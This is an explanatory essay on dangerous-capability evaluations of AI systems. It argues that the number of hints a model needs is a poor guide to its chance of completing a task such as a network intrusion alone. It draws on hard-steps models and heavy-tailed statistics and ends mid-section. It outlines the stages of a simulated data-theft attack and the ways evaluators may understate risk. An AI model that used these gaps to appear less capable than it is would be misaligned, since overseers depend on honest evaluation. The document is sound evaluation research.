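# Why the number of hints an AI needs says little about its chance of succeeding alone when one step is the bottleneck

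## How a task's chance of success breaks down into steps

Before releasing an AI system, a company usually tests whether the system can do certain dangerous things, such as breaking into a corporate network without human help. To report that it cannot, the developer argues that the system could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting, even with all its restrictions removed. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) calls this an inability argument. Developers still make this kind of argument where they can. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), none of the three models in that family reaches the company's High threshold for AI self-improvement, though OpenAI treats all three as High in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk.

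An inability argument has to estimate the chance of success numerically, because people will run a released system many times. Clymer and colleagues ask developers to show that the probability of a catastrophe during deployment stays below some threshold, such as 0.1%. Suppose a single success at some task would be a catastrophe, and users have the system attempt it a million times. To meet the 0.1% threshold, the chance of success per attempt has to stay below about one in a billion. If it were one in ten thousand, the million attempts would produce about a hundred successes, whereas if it were one in a trillion, the chance of even one success would be about one in a million. An evaluator who runs the task thirty times will most likely see thirty failures in either case.

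Call P the unaided success probability: the chance that one attempt completes the whole task with no hints and from the normal starting point.

### What plain repetition costs

The obvious way to measure P is end-to-end sampling, which means running the whole task many times and counting the successes. This method is simple and unbiased, and it works well for moderate values of P, but it is impractical for very small ones. Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024) point out in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* that the expected number of runs needed for one success is 1/P. If P is one in a trillion and each run takes a minute, that is nearly two million years of running time. A good estimate also needs more than one success. The relative error after N runs is roughly 1/√(NP), so estimating P to within ten percent takes about 100/P runs.

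An evaluator who runs any practical number of attempts will see only failures. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same point about rare text outputs, where the plain sampling estimate will almost certainly be zero. N failures in a row do rule out values of P above roughly 3/N at 95% confidence. But thirty failures show only that P is below about one in ten, which doesn't help someone who needs to know whether P is under one in a billion.

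Zeros mislead even when P is not especially small. In July 2025 OpenAI published test results for ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse the web and run code. One test was a simulated attack in which the system had to gain administrator rights on a small network, and ChatGPT agent failed all 16 unaided runs. When OpenAI repeated the test for its GPT-5 system card the following month, it used 30 runs, and ChatGPT agent succeeded once. OpenAI put the better showing down to the larger number of trials, which is plausible. If the true rate is one in thirty, a batch of 16 runs contains no success 58% of the time. (One success in thirty is itself a very rough estimate of the rate.)

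### Multiplying probabilities, adding bits

Hard tasks usually consist of steps, and P has a simple relation to them. Let p₁ be the chance of passing the first step, p₂ the chance of passing the second once the system has passed the first, and so on up to pₙ. Each of these is a step probability: the chance of passing a given step in one try, once the system has passed all the earlier ones. The chain rule of probability then gives

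P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ.

The formula holds even if the steps are not independent. Suppose that misreading the layout of a network tends to cause failure at both step 2 and step 5. Runs that pass step 2 will then do better than average at step 5, and p₅ already accounts for this because it covers only runs that reach step 5. The formula does assume that every successful run goes through the listed steps in order. If the system could also succeed by another route, the product omits that route and is too low.

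Products of small numbers are awkward to compare, so it helps to take logarithms. The surprisal of an event with probability p is −log₂ p, in bits. A step that the system passes half the time has a surprisal of 1 bit, a step at 1/16 has 4 bits, and a certain step has none. Because logarithms turn products into sums, the surprisals of the steps add up to the surprisal of the whole task:

−log₂ P = s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ, where sᵢ = −log₂ pᵢ.

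Ten bits correspond to a factor of 1,024, or about three zeros. A chance of one in ten thousand is 13.3 bits, and one in a trillion is 39.9 bits.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, runs a simulated intrusion into a corporate network with 32 steps. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed all of them in 2 of 10 attempts, as Digital Watch reported in *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* (2026). If that rate is accurate, the whole task corresponds to 2.3 bits for the model. If all 32 steps were equally hard, each would account for about 0.07 bits, and the model would pass each one 95% of the time. But the same 2.3 bits could also come from 31 steps that the model almost never fails and a single step that it passes one time in five. The overall success rate can't be used to distinguish these two cases.

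### Hints, milestones and prepared states

When a system never finishes a task, evaluators can still learn something by helping it. An early and well-documented example comes from OpenAI (2025), in its system card for the models o3 and o4-mini. The task was to steal data from the simulated network of a small online retailer, and the intended attack had five stages:

1. Find the company's internal servers.
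2. Collect administrator credentials from a server that lacks authentication.
3. Log in to the store's dashboard.
4. Exploit a known flaw to run code on the web server.
5. Use that server's cloud credentials to reach the sensitive data.

A *hint* is information that evaluators give the system and that lets it pass a step it was failing. At the second stage, a hint might name the server that holds the credentials. The *hint count* is the number of steps at which the system received a hint before it finished the task. Each of these steps adds one to the count, whether the hint was a single word or three messages. A system that never finishes has no hint count, however much help it received.

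In practice, evaluators follow this definition loosely. In OpenAI's "With Hints" condition, the model received a rough plan of the attack along with the goal, and in another condition it received partial code for the solution. But the purpose was the same, and OpenAI wrote that it used these conditions to examine how much help the model needs to solve the task.

A *milestone* is a checkpoint on a prescribed route through the task, from which evaluators can start the system. They start it from a *prepared state*, which they set up as if the system had already completed the earlier steps. For the fourth stage of the retailer task, this would be a session already logged in to the dashboard. Unlike a hint, which gives the system information but still leaves it to carry out the step, a prepared state lets it skip the step. Running the system repeatedly from a prepared state gives a direct estimate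 of the probability that it completes the next step, and the milestone method multiplies these estimates together.

Evaluators can build a prepared state from a human-written solution or copy a situation that the system reached in an earlier run. The choice matters because a step probability is the chance of success from the situations in which the system actually arrives at the step. A human expert may leave tidier notes and fewer half-finished processes than the system would, which could make the next step easier or just unfamiliar. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) therefore relies on an explicit assumption that success rates from prepared states are at least as high as those from the states the system reaches in deployment. Testing from prepared states alone does not check this assumption.

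### Where the difficulty sits

A step's share, w, is its surprisal divided by the task's total surprisal, so the shares of all the steps add up to one. A *bottleneck step* is a step whose share is more than one half. OpenAI used the word "bottleneck" for the fourth stage of the retailer task, running code on the web server, without giving its probability. The definition here is stricter and requires at least a fair estimate of each step's probability.

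The effective number of steps, 1/Σw², measures how widely the difficulty is spread, where w is each step's share of the difficulty. Economists use the same formula to express a market's concentration as an equivalent number of equal-sized firms. If n steps are equally hard, each share is 1/n and the effective number is n. If one step accounts for all the difficulty, the effective number is 1. Steps that the system always passes have a share of zero, so an evaluator cannot raise the figure by adding trivial steps. A bottleneck step has a share above a half, so its square alone is more than a quarter and the task's effective number is always below four.

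Two invented tasks show how much the step probabilities can vary while P stays fixed. Task A has ten steps, and the system passes each with probability 1/16. Task B also has ten steps, but nine have probability 1/2 each and the tenth has probability 2⁻³¹, or about one in 2.1 billion.

| | Task A | Task B |
|---|---|---|
| Surprisal of the steps | 10 × 4 bits | 9 × 1 bit, 1 × 31 bits |
| Total surprisal | 40 bits | 40 bits |
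| Unaided success probability P | about 9 × 10⁻¹³ | about 9 × 10⁻¹³ |
| Largest share of any step | 10% | 77.5% |
| Effective number of steps | 10 | about 1.65 |

For Task B the sum of squares is 0.775² + 9 × 0.025², or 0.606, of which the nine easy steps contribute only about 0.006. The reciprocal of the sum is 1.65.

End-to-end sampling cannot distinguish Tasks A and B. Both need about 1.1 trillion runs for one expected success, so anyone who samples them will see only failures. But improving the system affects the two tasks very differently. Suppose a new version passes nine of the ten steps every time, including all nine easy steps in Task B. P then rises from about one in a trillion to one in 16 in Task A, where only one step at 1/16 remains, but to only one in 2.1 billion in Task B, where the hard step remains.

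Tasks A and B also differ if the system can keep its progress. P describes a single attempt that starts from the beginning and ends at the first failure, but real attackers may be able to save their work and try again from where they got stuck. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues show that the risk from a long campaign of attempts depends heavily on what a failure erases. If a failure leaves all earlier progress in place, Task A takes 160 tries on average, sixteen for each step, while Task B takes about 2.1 billion, nearly all of them at the tenth step.

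The effective number of steps depends on how someone divides the task. If an evaluator could split the 31-bit step into 31 successive one-bit stages, Task B would have 40 equally hard steps, an effective number of 40, and no bottleneck, but P would stay the same. So whether a task has a bottleneck depends on the particular list of steps. The list also determines how much one hint can cover, because the hint count goes up by one per step, however large the step is.

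### The question about hints

Hints appeal to evaluators because a few assisted runs can show where a system gets stuck and whether it can finish once someone gets it past that point, while measuring P directly might take a trillion runs. The amount of help a system needs also seems to show how far it is from succeeding alone. A system that needs help at seven steps looks further from success than one that needs help at one. Clymer and colleagues recommend that developers demonstrate a "margin of safety", meaning evidence that a system is far from having the dangerous capability. They suggest measuring performance on component tasks and on easier versions of the full task. A task with hints is one kind of easier version.

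Whether it really is further away depends on how the hint count relates to P. Suppose an evaluator knows that a system failed a task alone and then finished it with hints at h of its steps, but does not know any of the step probabilities. What can the evaluator infer about P from h?

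## What a hint count measures and what it leaves out

What a hint count measures depends on when the evaluators step in. Suppose the system tries each step in turn, up to N times, and moves on as soon as a try works. If all N tries fail, the evaluators give it a hint that gets it past the step. Suppose also that the tries at a step are independent, and that a hint leaves the system in the same position as passing the step alone would have.

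A step with probability p then needs a hint with probability (1 − p)ᴺ, which is the chance of N failures in a row. Adding this up over the steps gives the expected hint count:

expected h = (1 − p₁)ᴺ + (1 − p₂)ᴺ + … + (1 − pₙ)ᴺ.

P, the chance of succeeding alone, and the expected hint count depend on the same step probabilities. P is the product of those probabilities, so if the AI becomes ten times less likely to get one step right, P becomes ten times smaller. But the expected hint count is a sum, and each step adds at most one hint to it, however hard the step is.

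### A threshold near 1/N

With N = 100, the chance that a step needs a hint changes with its difficulty as follows.

| Step probability | Surprisal | Chance that the step needs a hint |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1 bit | about 10⁻³⁰ |
| 1/10 | 3.3 bits | 0.00003 |
| 3/100 | 5.1 bits | 0.05 |
| 1/100 | 6.6 bits | 0.37 |
| 1/1,000 | 10.0 bits | 0.905 |
| 1/10,000 | 13.3 bits | 0.990 |
| 10⁻¹² | 39.9 bits | 0.9999999999 |

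Nearly all of the change happens between probabilities of 3/100 and 1/1,000, a range of about five bits. So the hint count is roughly the number of steps whose probability is below about 1/N.

The evaluators choose N, and their choice can reverse a comparison. Suppose Tasks A and B have the same P, but Task A has ten steps at 1/16 each, while Task B has nine easy steps and one very hard one. If the evaluators allow ten tries per step, they should expect the system to need about five hints in Task A and one in Task B, so Task B looks closer to success. If they allow a hundred, the system will almost never need a hint in Task A (0.016 on average) but will still need one in Task B, so Task A looks closer. Because the evaluators let the system retry each step without losing its earlier progress, a hint count of zero does not mean that it can do the task in a single attempt.

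The limit is often a token budget rather than a number of tries (tokens are the short pieces of text a model reads and writes). In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks with far larger token budgets than usual. Scores rose substantially on several benchmarks, including the cybersecurity ones. A system that needs a hint under a small budget may therefore need none under a large one.

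*EscapeBench* (Qian, Han and colleagues, 2024) used a rule close to the one above. Language models played text versions of room-escape games in 36 settings, and received a hint whenever they went 50 actions in a row without completing a key step or picking up a new tool. GPT-4o needed 10.3 hints per game on average, Claude 3.5 Sonnet needed 9.0 and the average human 4.3. With added software that kept a list of unsolved puzzles and proposed uses for tools, GPT-4o's average fell to 5.0. Under the threshold model, this means that about five steps per game rose above a probability of roughly one in fifty. The steps that still needed hints could have any probability below that.

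One of the games has a lock with an eight-digit code. A system that can only guess blindly has a one in a hundred million chance per guess, so it will almost certainly need a hint. It will usually also need a hint for a step that it passes once in 500 actions, and each hint adds one to the count.

EscapeBench also departs from the model because its tries are not independent. Qian and colleagues set the AI models to always choose their most likely output, and found that all of them tended to repeat actions that had just failed. Fifty such actions are much weaker evidence than fifty independent tries. Suppose a system settles on a sensible plan in half of its runs and passes a step on one try in five, and in the other half it settles on a hopeless plan and never passes. Its step probability is 1/10. If its tries were independent, it would almost never fail a hundred times in a row, but it does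 so in half of its runs. The results that follow assume independence, so they are the best case for the hint count.

### A floor but no ceiling

Needing a hint does set a minimum difficulty for a step. If the system fails the step a hundred times in a row, the 3/N rule puts its chance of success on each try below about 3/100 at 95% confidence, so the step's surprisal is at least about five bits. The failures don't set a maximum, so the surprisal could be 13, 40 or 100 bits, or infinite if the step is impossible for the system.

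The situation is different when the system passes a step without help. If its probability were below 1/2,000, the system would have less than a 5% chance of passing even once in a hundred tries. So at the same level of confidence the surprisal is at most about 11 bits. If the system passes on the very first try, the limit drops to 4.3 bits. (An evaluator who records only the hint count throws this detail away.)

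When a very hard task has a bottleneck step, that step's surprisal is well above 11 bits, so the AI will almost certainly need a hint for it. The evaluators therefore get upper and lower bounds for the steps that contribute little to the total surprisal, but only a lower bound for the step that contributes most. That lower bound rises by only one bit each time N, the number of tries, doubles, so raising it to 30 bits would take about three billion failures.

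This is a problem for both sides of an argument about risk. A developer arguing that a system is incapable may need to show that P is below one in a billion, but one hint after a hundred failures only supports the claim that P is below about 3/100. A critic who believes the system is close to succeeding needs to show that P is above some value, and a hint sets no lower limit on P.

The same gap appears in a model of how intelligent life arises. Brandon Carter introduced the model in 1983, and *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) builds on it. Life has to pass a series of steps before its planet becomes uninhabitable, and each step has a constant chance of happening per unit of time. A step is hard if its expected waiting time is much longer than the time available. On the rare planets where every step happened in time,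 each hard step took on average (T − E)/(n + 1), where T is the time available, E is the time the easy steps need and n is the number of hard steps. This average doesn't depend on how hard the individual step is.

*Great Filter* quotes an example from Hanson in which someone has one hour to pick five locks by trial and error. The locks' expected times are 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours. In the rare cases where all five open within the hour, the two easiest locks take about their expected times, but the 10-hour and 100-hour locks each take 0.24 hours on average. This is because when a lock's expected time is much longer than the hour, success is about equally likely at any moment within it. Making such a lock harder makes success rarer but barely changes how long the lock takes in the successful attempts.

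Hints have a similar effect, because evaluators give the hint before they can observe how rarely the system passes a bottleneck step, and that rate depends on p. Researchers can still estimate the number of hard steps in Earth's history from the timing of events, and Hanson and colleagues report estimates of roughly 3 to 9. Cancer researchers use the same model to estimate how many mutations a tumour needed. In both fields, researchers can estimate the number of hard steps without learning how hard each one was, and a hint count has the same limitation.

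### What a hundred failures can distinguish

The size of the gap is easy to calculate. Take a task in which the system passes every step reliably except one. It fails that step a hundred times, the evaluators give it a hint, and it finishes with a hint count of one. Compare two hypotheses about the difficult step:

- If p = 10⁻⁴, the probability of a hundred failures is 0.9999¹⁰⁰, or 0.990.
- If p = 10⁻¹², it is 0.9999999999.

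The ratio of the two, called the likelihood ratio, is 1.01, and the result should shift the odds between the hypotheses by that factor. An evaluator who thought the hypotheses equally likely before the test should now give the smaller value a probability of 50.25%. To favour the smaller value by 20 to 1, the evaluator would need about 30,000 failures.

More generally, the chance of N failures is close to e^(−Np), which is nearly 1 for every p far below 1/N. Wu and Hilton (2024) note in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* that a sample containing no case of the rare output can't be used to tell a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ from one of 10⁻²⁰. They checked their own estimates, for probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, against true values they got by running small models on 2³² (about 4.3 billion) random inputs. That is feasible when one sample takes a fraction of a second,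 but an attempt at a network intrusion can take hours.

Wu and Hilton also explain why errors at this scale are easy to overlook. Under squared error, the usual measure, mistaking 10⁻¹² for 10⁻⁴ gives an error of only about 10⁻⁸. They instead score estimates by the ratio between the estimated and the true probability, which makes the same mistake very large. The ratio is the measure that matters for a system that people will run millions of times.

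Because the failures give so little information about how small p is, an evaluator's conclusion depends mostly on what they believed beforehand. Suppose one evaluator starts out thinking the step's surprisal is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 40 bits. After a hundred failures, the middle of the remaining range is about 24 bits, or a probability of one in 14 million. A second evaluator, who starts with a range of 0 to 60 bits, ends up at about 34 bits, or one in 14 billion. Both saw the same test and the same hint, but their estimates differ a thousandfold because they chose different upper limits for the range.

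A related difficulty comes up in training. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) studies a method in which a model attempts each mathematics problem a few times and learns from an automatic check of its answers. With eight attempts per problem, the observed success rate can only be a multiple of 1/8. A problem that the model solves once in 50 attempts will show 0/8 about 85% of the time, although 256 attempts would almost certainly solve it. A problem that it would solve once in a trillion attempts also shows 0/8, so a run of failures doesn't distinguish problems the model can almost solve from those it has practically no chance of solving. Even among problems with no success in 256 attempts, Chen and colleagues found that a fair number became solvable during training.

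### Counts that put tasks in the wrong order

The hint count does not always rank tasks correctly. In the table below, N is 100, and Tasks C, D and E have no difficult steps apart from those listed.

| Task | Difficult steps | P | Total surprisal | Expected hint count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | ten at 1/16 | 9 × 10⁻¹³ | 40 bits | 0.02 |
| C | five at 10⁻³ | 10⁻¹⁵ | 49.8 bits | 4.5 |
| D | one at 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁴ | 13.3 bits | 0.99 |
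| E | one at 10⁻³⁰ | 10⁻³⁰ | 99.7 bits | 1.00 |

The system is a thousand trillion times less likely to succeed on Task E than on Task C, even though Task E needs one hint and Task C usually needs four or five. The hint count ranks Tasks C and D correctly, so it doesn't always reverse the order. But Tasks D and E need almost the same number of hints, and their probabilities of success differ by 26 orders of magnitude. Task A needs the fewest hints of all, yet its probability of success is about a hundred million times smaller than Task D's.

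More careful hinting would not fix this. If the evaluators repeated the whole procedure a thousand times and averaged the counts, they would get 0.99 for Task D and 1.00 for Task E, because the system would pass the difficult step of Task D unaided in about ten of the repetitions. Those successes would be evidence about p, but they would come from the roughly 100,000 extra tries, not from the hints.

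### One hint or three

The count also depends on how the evaluators divide their help into hints. Three adjacent steps, each of which the AI has a 10⁻³ chance of completing alone, will usually need three hints. If the evaluators cover all three steps in one message, the count falls to one, but the AI's chance of completing all three alone is still 10⁻⁹.

Splitting a step can raise or lower the expected hint count. Suppose a step has 30 bits and N = 100. As a single step, it needs one hint. If the evaluators can divide it into three stages of 10 bits and let the system retry each stage separately, the expected count rises to 2.7, because each stage is still below the threshold. With six stages of 5 bits, the count drops to 0.25, and with ten stages of 3 bits the system will almost never need a hint, because in both cases every stage is above the threshold. P is about one in a billion throughout.

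Such a split is possible for the eight-digit lock if each dial clicks at the correct digit. The system can then find the digits one at a time, with a 1/10 chance per guess, and a hundred guesses per dial are nearly always enough. If the lock is silent until all eight digits are right, finding the combination is a single step, and the system needs a hint for it. A system that guesses blindly and gets one try at each digit has a P of 10⁻⁸ with either lock.

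Researchers divide help in different ways. *Self-Hinting Language Models Enhance Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses three levels of hint, from a pointer to the key concept to detailed guidance. The *Kwai Keye-VL 1.5 Technical Report* (2025) uses five, and goes through them in order on difficult problems. Both use hints for training, where the number of levels is a matter of convenience. But if an evaluator counted messages instead of steps, a system that needed the most explicit hint would score three on one scale and five on the other. Counting steps avoids this problem, but evaluators still have to decide what counts as one step. If they merged the 32 steps of the UK AI Security Institute's simulated network intrusion into eight larger ones, a system that had needed help at four neighbouring steps might need it at only one.

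### Is a system that needs one hint close?

Someone who uses hint counts could accept all of this and still reasonably reply that a system that needs one hint can do everything else in the task, so it must be close to success, whatever the exact probability of the missing step.

A system facing Task E is close to success in steps but not in probability. *Closeness in steps* is the number of steps the system cannot manage without help, which is one for Task E. *Closeness in probability* is how far P is from 1, measured by the surprisal of the whole task, which is 99.7 bits for Task E. Both descriptions are correct, and which one matters depends on the decision someone has to make.

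Needing only a few hints matters a great deal if a user can supply the missing step. Let q be the chance that a user knows the step and p the chance that the system finds it alone, and suppose the system is reliable on every other step. An attempt then succeeds with probability q + (1 − q)p. If one user in a thousand knows the step, a million users with one attempt each will produce about 1,100 successes when p is 10⁻⁴ and about 1,000 when p is 10⁻¹². These totals are close, even though p differs by a factor of 100 million, because most successes come from users who give the hint themselves. If no user knows the step, the expected number of successes is 100 in the first case and one-millionth in the second.

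So for a system that will work alongside people, the evaluator should focus on q instead of p. The hint count doesn't measure q either. A reminder to check whether a server requires a password and a working exploit for an unpublished flaw each count as one hint, but almost anyone could give the reminder and very few people could write the exploit. To estimate q, an evaluator has to look at the hint's content and judge how many likely users know it or could find it out.

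METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, draws a similar distinction in its 2024 guidelines for evaluators. It calls a failure "spurious" if a small fix would remove it across nearly all tasks. Examples include a refusal to answer and a bug that cuts off the instructions. Evaluators may patch over a spurious failure and continue the run. They should leave "real" failures, which include a lack of facts specific to one task, in place in the final test. This is sensible for measuring what a system could do alone after modest improvements. But a user who knows the missing fact could remove a "real" failure in seconds, so the risk from people and systems working together needs its own assessment.

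Measuring how many steps a system is from success also helps developers improve it, since it shows where to work. McFadyen and colleagues score the network intrusion by the share of its 32 steps that a model completes. A model that completes 31 of them scores 97%, and its developers know which skill to train next. The score doesn't show how much training that skill will take. *Hint Tuning* (2026) found in experiments with worked solutions that particular passages mattered far more than how much of the solution a model saw, so the last missing step may well be the hardest.

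For some bottleneck steps, a probability of 10⁻¹² is plausibly unrealistic, because a model good enough to do all the rest would find the missing step by chance now and then. If the step is a choice among twenty commands and the system varies its choices, it will probably try the right one before long. This doesn't apply to steps that depend on information the system doesn't have. A blind guess at a random 128-bit encryption key succeeds with probability 3 × 10⁻³⁹, however good the system is at everything else. An evaluator who can show that a bottleneck step has a probability of at least one in a million can combine this with the hint and place p between 10⁻⁶ and about 3/100. This range is useful, but its lower end comes entirely from the argument about the step.

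Help can be a good predictor of quantities other than P for a single task. In *Hinted Scaling Laws*, van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026) gave small models varying amounts of help with school mathematics problems. The help came from a stronger model that had seen the solutions. The researchers used the results to forecast the unaided accuracy of a model trained with a thousand times as much computation, and came within three percentage points of the true figure of 25.9%. But accuracy is an average over many problems, and it would barely change if one problem's success probability were 10⁻¹² instead of 10⁻⁴.

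## When difficulty is even enough for counting to work

An average over many mathematics problems can be easy to forecast even when the individual problems are not, and the same could be true of a sum over many steps. If every step that needed a hint had a surprisal of 10 bits, three hints would mean 30 bits, or a probability of about one in a billion, and five would mean 50 bits. Even if the surprisals varied a little from step to step, the differences would partly cancel in the total.

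Counting hints also works only if the steps the system passes without help are easy enough to ignore. In Task A they were not, since the ten steps added up to 40 bits even though the system almost never needed a hint.

### How far the errors cancel

Suppose a system needs hints at h steps, and treat their surprisals as independent draws from a distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The expected total is hμ. The variances of independent quantities add up, so the variance of the total is hσ² and its standard deviation is σ√h. Dividing this by the expected total gives

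relative error of the total = (σ/μ)/√h.

Quadrupling the number of hints therefore halves the relative error. But each bit changes P by a factor of two, so the accuracy of P depends on the error in bits, σ√h, which grows with the number of hints. The table shows both errors for hinted steps whose difficulty follows an exponential distribution with a mean, and therefore a standard deviation, of 10 bits.

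| Hint count | Expected total | Relative error | Error in bits | Error in P, as a factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 bits | 100% | 10 | about 10³ |
| 4 | 40 bits | 50% | 20 | about 10⁶ |
| 9 | 90 bits | 33% | 30 | about 10⁹ |
| 100 | 1,000 bits | 10% | 100 | about 10³⁰ |

With nine hints, an error of one standard deviation either way puts P between about 10⁻³⁶ and 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating P to within a factor of ten would require a σ of about 1.1 bits, which means the probabilities of the hinted steps would typically lie within a factor of about two of their median.

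A rough answer may still be good enough. If a developer only needs P to be below one in a billion, the total must be at least 30 bits. In this example, nine hinted steps would fall short of that about 0.4% of the time.

However, this calculation assumes an average of 10 bits, which the number of hints doesn't measure. If the true average were 8 bits, the estimate for nine hints would be 18 bits too high, making P too low by a factor of about 260,000. This error doesn't cancel out, because each additional hint adds another two bits to it. And if even one hinted step in a hundred is impossible for the system, the average is infinite.

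The steps may also be hard for the same reason, such as the system's weakness at reading unfamiliar code, in which case their surprisals will tend to be high or low together. If every pair of surprisals has a correlation of 0.5, the error for nine hints rises from 30 bits to 67.

A safer argument for high counts doesn't need the average. If a system fails a step in a hundred independent attempts, the step's difficulty is about five bits or more. Nine such steps add up to at least about 45 bits, which puts P below roughly one in ten trillion. A long list of hints is therefore real evidence that a system is unlikely to succeed alone.

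### When one step outweighs the rest

How well the errors cancel depends on how common extremely hard steps are. Foss, Korshunov and Zachary (2013), in *An Introduction to Heavy-Tailed and Subexponential Distributions*, call a distribution light-tailed if the chance of exceeding x falls at least exponentially fast as x grows. If surprisals are light-tailed, each further ten bits of difficulty makes steps that hard rarer by at least some fixed factor. In a heavy-tailed distribution, the chance of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential.

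*The Fundamentals of Heavy Tails*, by Nair, Wierman and Zwart, gives the example of a class of students whose total height and total number of Twitter followers are both surprisingly large. The total height is probably large because many students are somewhat taller than average, since nobody is 20 feet tall, while the follower total is probably large because one student is a celebrity. Earthquake deaths follow the same pattern as follower counts. Of about 320,000 worldwide in 2010, an estimated 316,000 came from a single earthquake in Haiti.

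The mathematical version of this is the principle of a single big jump. Take n independent, non-negative quantities with the same distribution, and let q be the chance that any given one exceeds some large value x. The chance that at least one of them exceeds x is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ, which is close to nq when q is small. The sum can't be smaller than its largest term, so its chance of exceeding x is at least this high. With a light tail it is usually much higher, because many moderately large terms can add up to x. For nearly all heavy-tailed distributions in practical use, Foss and colleagues show that the two chances become equal as x grows:

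Pr(sum > x) ≈ n × Pr(one term > x).

When a heavy-tailed sum exceeds an extremely large threshold x, one term almost certainly exceeds x by itself. If surprisals are heavy-tailed, then in a task with an extremely high total, one step will almost always account for most of it, while the other steps add ordinary amounts. Having more steps makes such totals more likely mainly by giving more chances for a step with enormous surprisal to appear.

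Two invented distributions show how large the difference can be. Both average 10 bits per hinted step, and each task has nine such steps.

- *Exponential (light tail).* The total exceeds 200 bits about 0.2% of the time. The chance that one step exceeds 200 bits by itself is only about two in a hundred million.
- *Pareto (heavy tail).* Here the chance that a step exceeds x bits is (5/x)², for x of at least 5. One step exceeds 200 bits by itself about 0.6% of the time, roughly 300,000 times as often as in the exponential case.

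This Pareto distribution also has an infinite standard deviation, so the error formula gives no finite answer for it. (The single-big-jump rule is a limit, and at 200 bits the eight other steps, which average 80 bits between them, still contribute noticeably.)

A light tail doesn't guarantee an even split either. Foss and colleagues work out how two independent Weibull terms divide a known total. The tail of a Weibull distribution gets heavier as its shape parameter falls. With a shape of 2, each term tends to contribute about half. With a shape of 1, the exponential distribution, every split is equally likely. With a shape of 0.5, one term contributes nearly everything, and its share rises as the total grows.

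If the surprisals of nine steps are drawn independently from the same exponential distribution, the largest makes up 31% of the total on average, and has a 3.5% chance of being a bottleneck, meaning more than half of the total. Counting hints is a reasonable guide to such tasks, at least in relative terms. But with only two hinted steps, one always has at least half of their combined surprisal.

We can only learn which kind of tail the steps of real AI tasks have by measuring them, but heavy tails can arise in a simple way. Suppose a step requires the system to guess several unknown settings, so that the step's surprisal is the number of settings multiplied by the bits in each. Foss and colleagues note that the product of two independent exponential quantities is heavy-tailed, even though each quantity has a light tail. If the number of settings and the bits per setting are roughly exponential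 and independent, a few steps will be far harder than the rest.

A step's surprisal can be enormous when the step is a blind search. *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare* (Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a protein chain with 300 units, which could fold into more than 10²⁸⁵ shapes. Finding one particular shape by a random guess would have a surprisal of about 947 bits. Yet most proteins fold within seconds, because differences in energy guide them towards the right shape. The size of a search space therefore gives a step's surprisal only if nothing guides the search, as with the lock whose dials don't click.

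### One hinted step

When h is 1, the error formula reduces to σ/μ. There is only one step, so no other step's error can offset its own, and the uncertainty about the total equals the uncertainty about that step, whether the tail is light or heavy.

Hinted steps can vary widely in difficulty even when an evaluator knows more about them than is realistic. For example, an evaluator might know that they have at least 5 bits and average 10, and that the part above 5 bits follows an exponential distribution. The middle 90% of steps would then range from 5.3 to 20 bits, or from a one in 38 chance of success to one in a million. The Pareto distribution above, which has the same minimum and average, raises the upper end only slightly, to 22 bits. The difference is much larger for the hardest 0.1% of steps, which have at least 40 bits under the exponential distribution and at least 158 under the Pareto.

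An evaluator with a single hint has to know the distribution of step difficulty before the test, and even then can't tell where the step falls in it. With a hundred hints, the evaluator could at least hope the sample was typical.

### Why a successful run does not reveal the bottleneck

When the system does succeed alone, against the odds, the very hard steps take about equally long, as the lock-picker's two hardest locks did. The step that took longest in that run may therefore not be the hardest.

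Hanson (1998), in *The Great Filter*, gives a short derivation. Suppose a task has n hard steps in a fixed order and the system has a total time T. It can keep retrying a step, with a constant chance of success per unit of time, so that step i has an expected waiting time aᵢ. The probability density for passing step i after time t is

(1/aᵢ) × e^(−t/aᵢ).

If aᵢ is much longer than T, the exponential factor stays close to 1 for the whole of the available time. The density is then nearly flat at 1/aᵢ. Multiplying the densities of all the steps gives about 1/(a₁ × a₂ × … × aₙ) for every combination of durations that fits into T. The combinations that fit have a total volume of Tⁿ/n!, so

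chance of finishing in time ≈ Tⁿ / (n! × a₁ × a₂ × … × aₙ).

Dividing the joint density by this chance gives the density for successful runs alone. The waiting times cancel, leaving n!/Tⁿ, which is the same for every combination of durations and does not depend on which step took which time. Each step takes T/(n + 1) on average, and so does the time left over at the end. *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (Carter, 2007) derives the same even spacing, with the r-th hard step finishing at r/(n + 1) of the available time on average.

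If an AI system has ten hours for a task with two hard steps, and each step has an expected waiting time of 1,000 hours, the system finishes in time about once in 20,000 runs. If the second step has an expected waiting time of a billion hours instead, the system finishes in time about once in 20 billion runs. In both cases, the successful runs spend an average of three hours and twenty minutes on each step.

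The cancellation isn't perfect, so a large enough collection of successful runs would eventually show a difference. With a single hard step, successes come on average after 49.92% of the available time if the step's expected waiting time is 100 times the time available, and after 50.00% if it is a billion times. The timing of successes varies so much that distinguishing these averages would take about half a million of them. With that many successes, it would be much easier to estimate P by counting the attempts.

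Snyder-Beattie and colleagues reached the same result by working backward from the dates of major steps in evolution to the difficulty of those steps. As the expected waiting times go to infinity, the likelihood of the observed dates levels off at a constant above zero. The dates therefore can't rule out even extreme difficulty, and the researchers had to set an upper limit on the waiting times before they could calculate. *Substantial extension of the lifetime of the terrestrial biosphere* (2024) notes that intelligent life could be extremely rare even if its evolution required only one hard step, because a hard step can be arbitrarily improbable.

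### What the hard-steps result assumes

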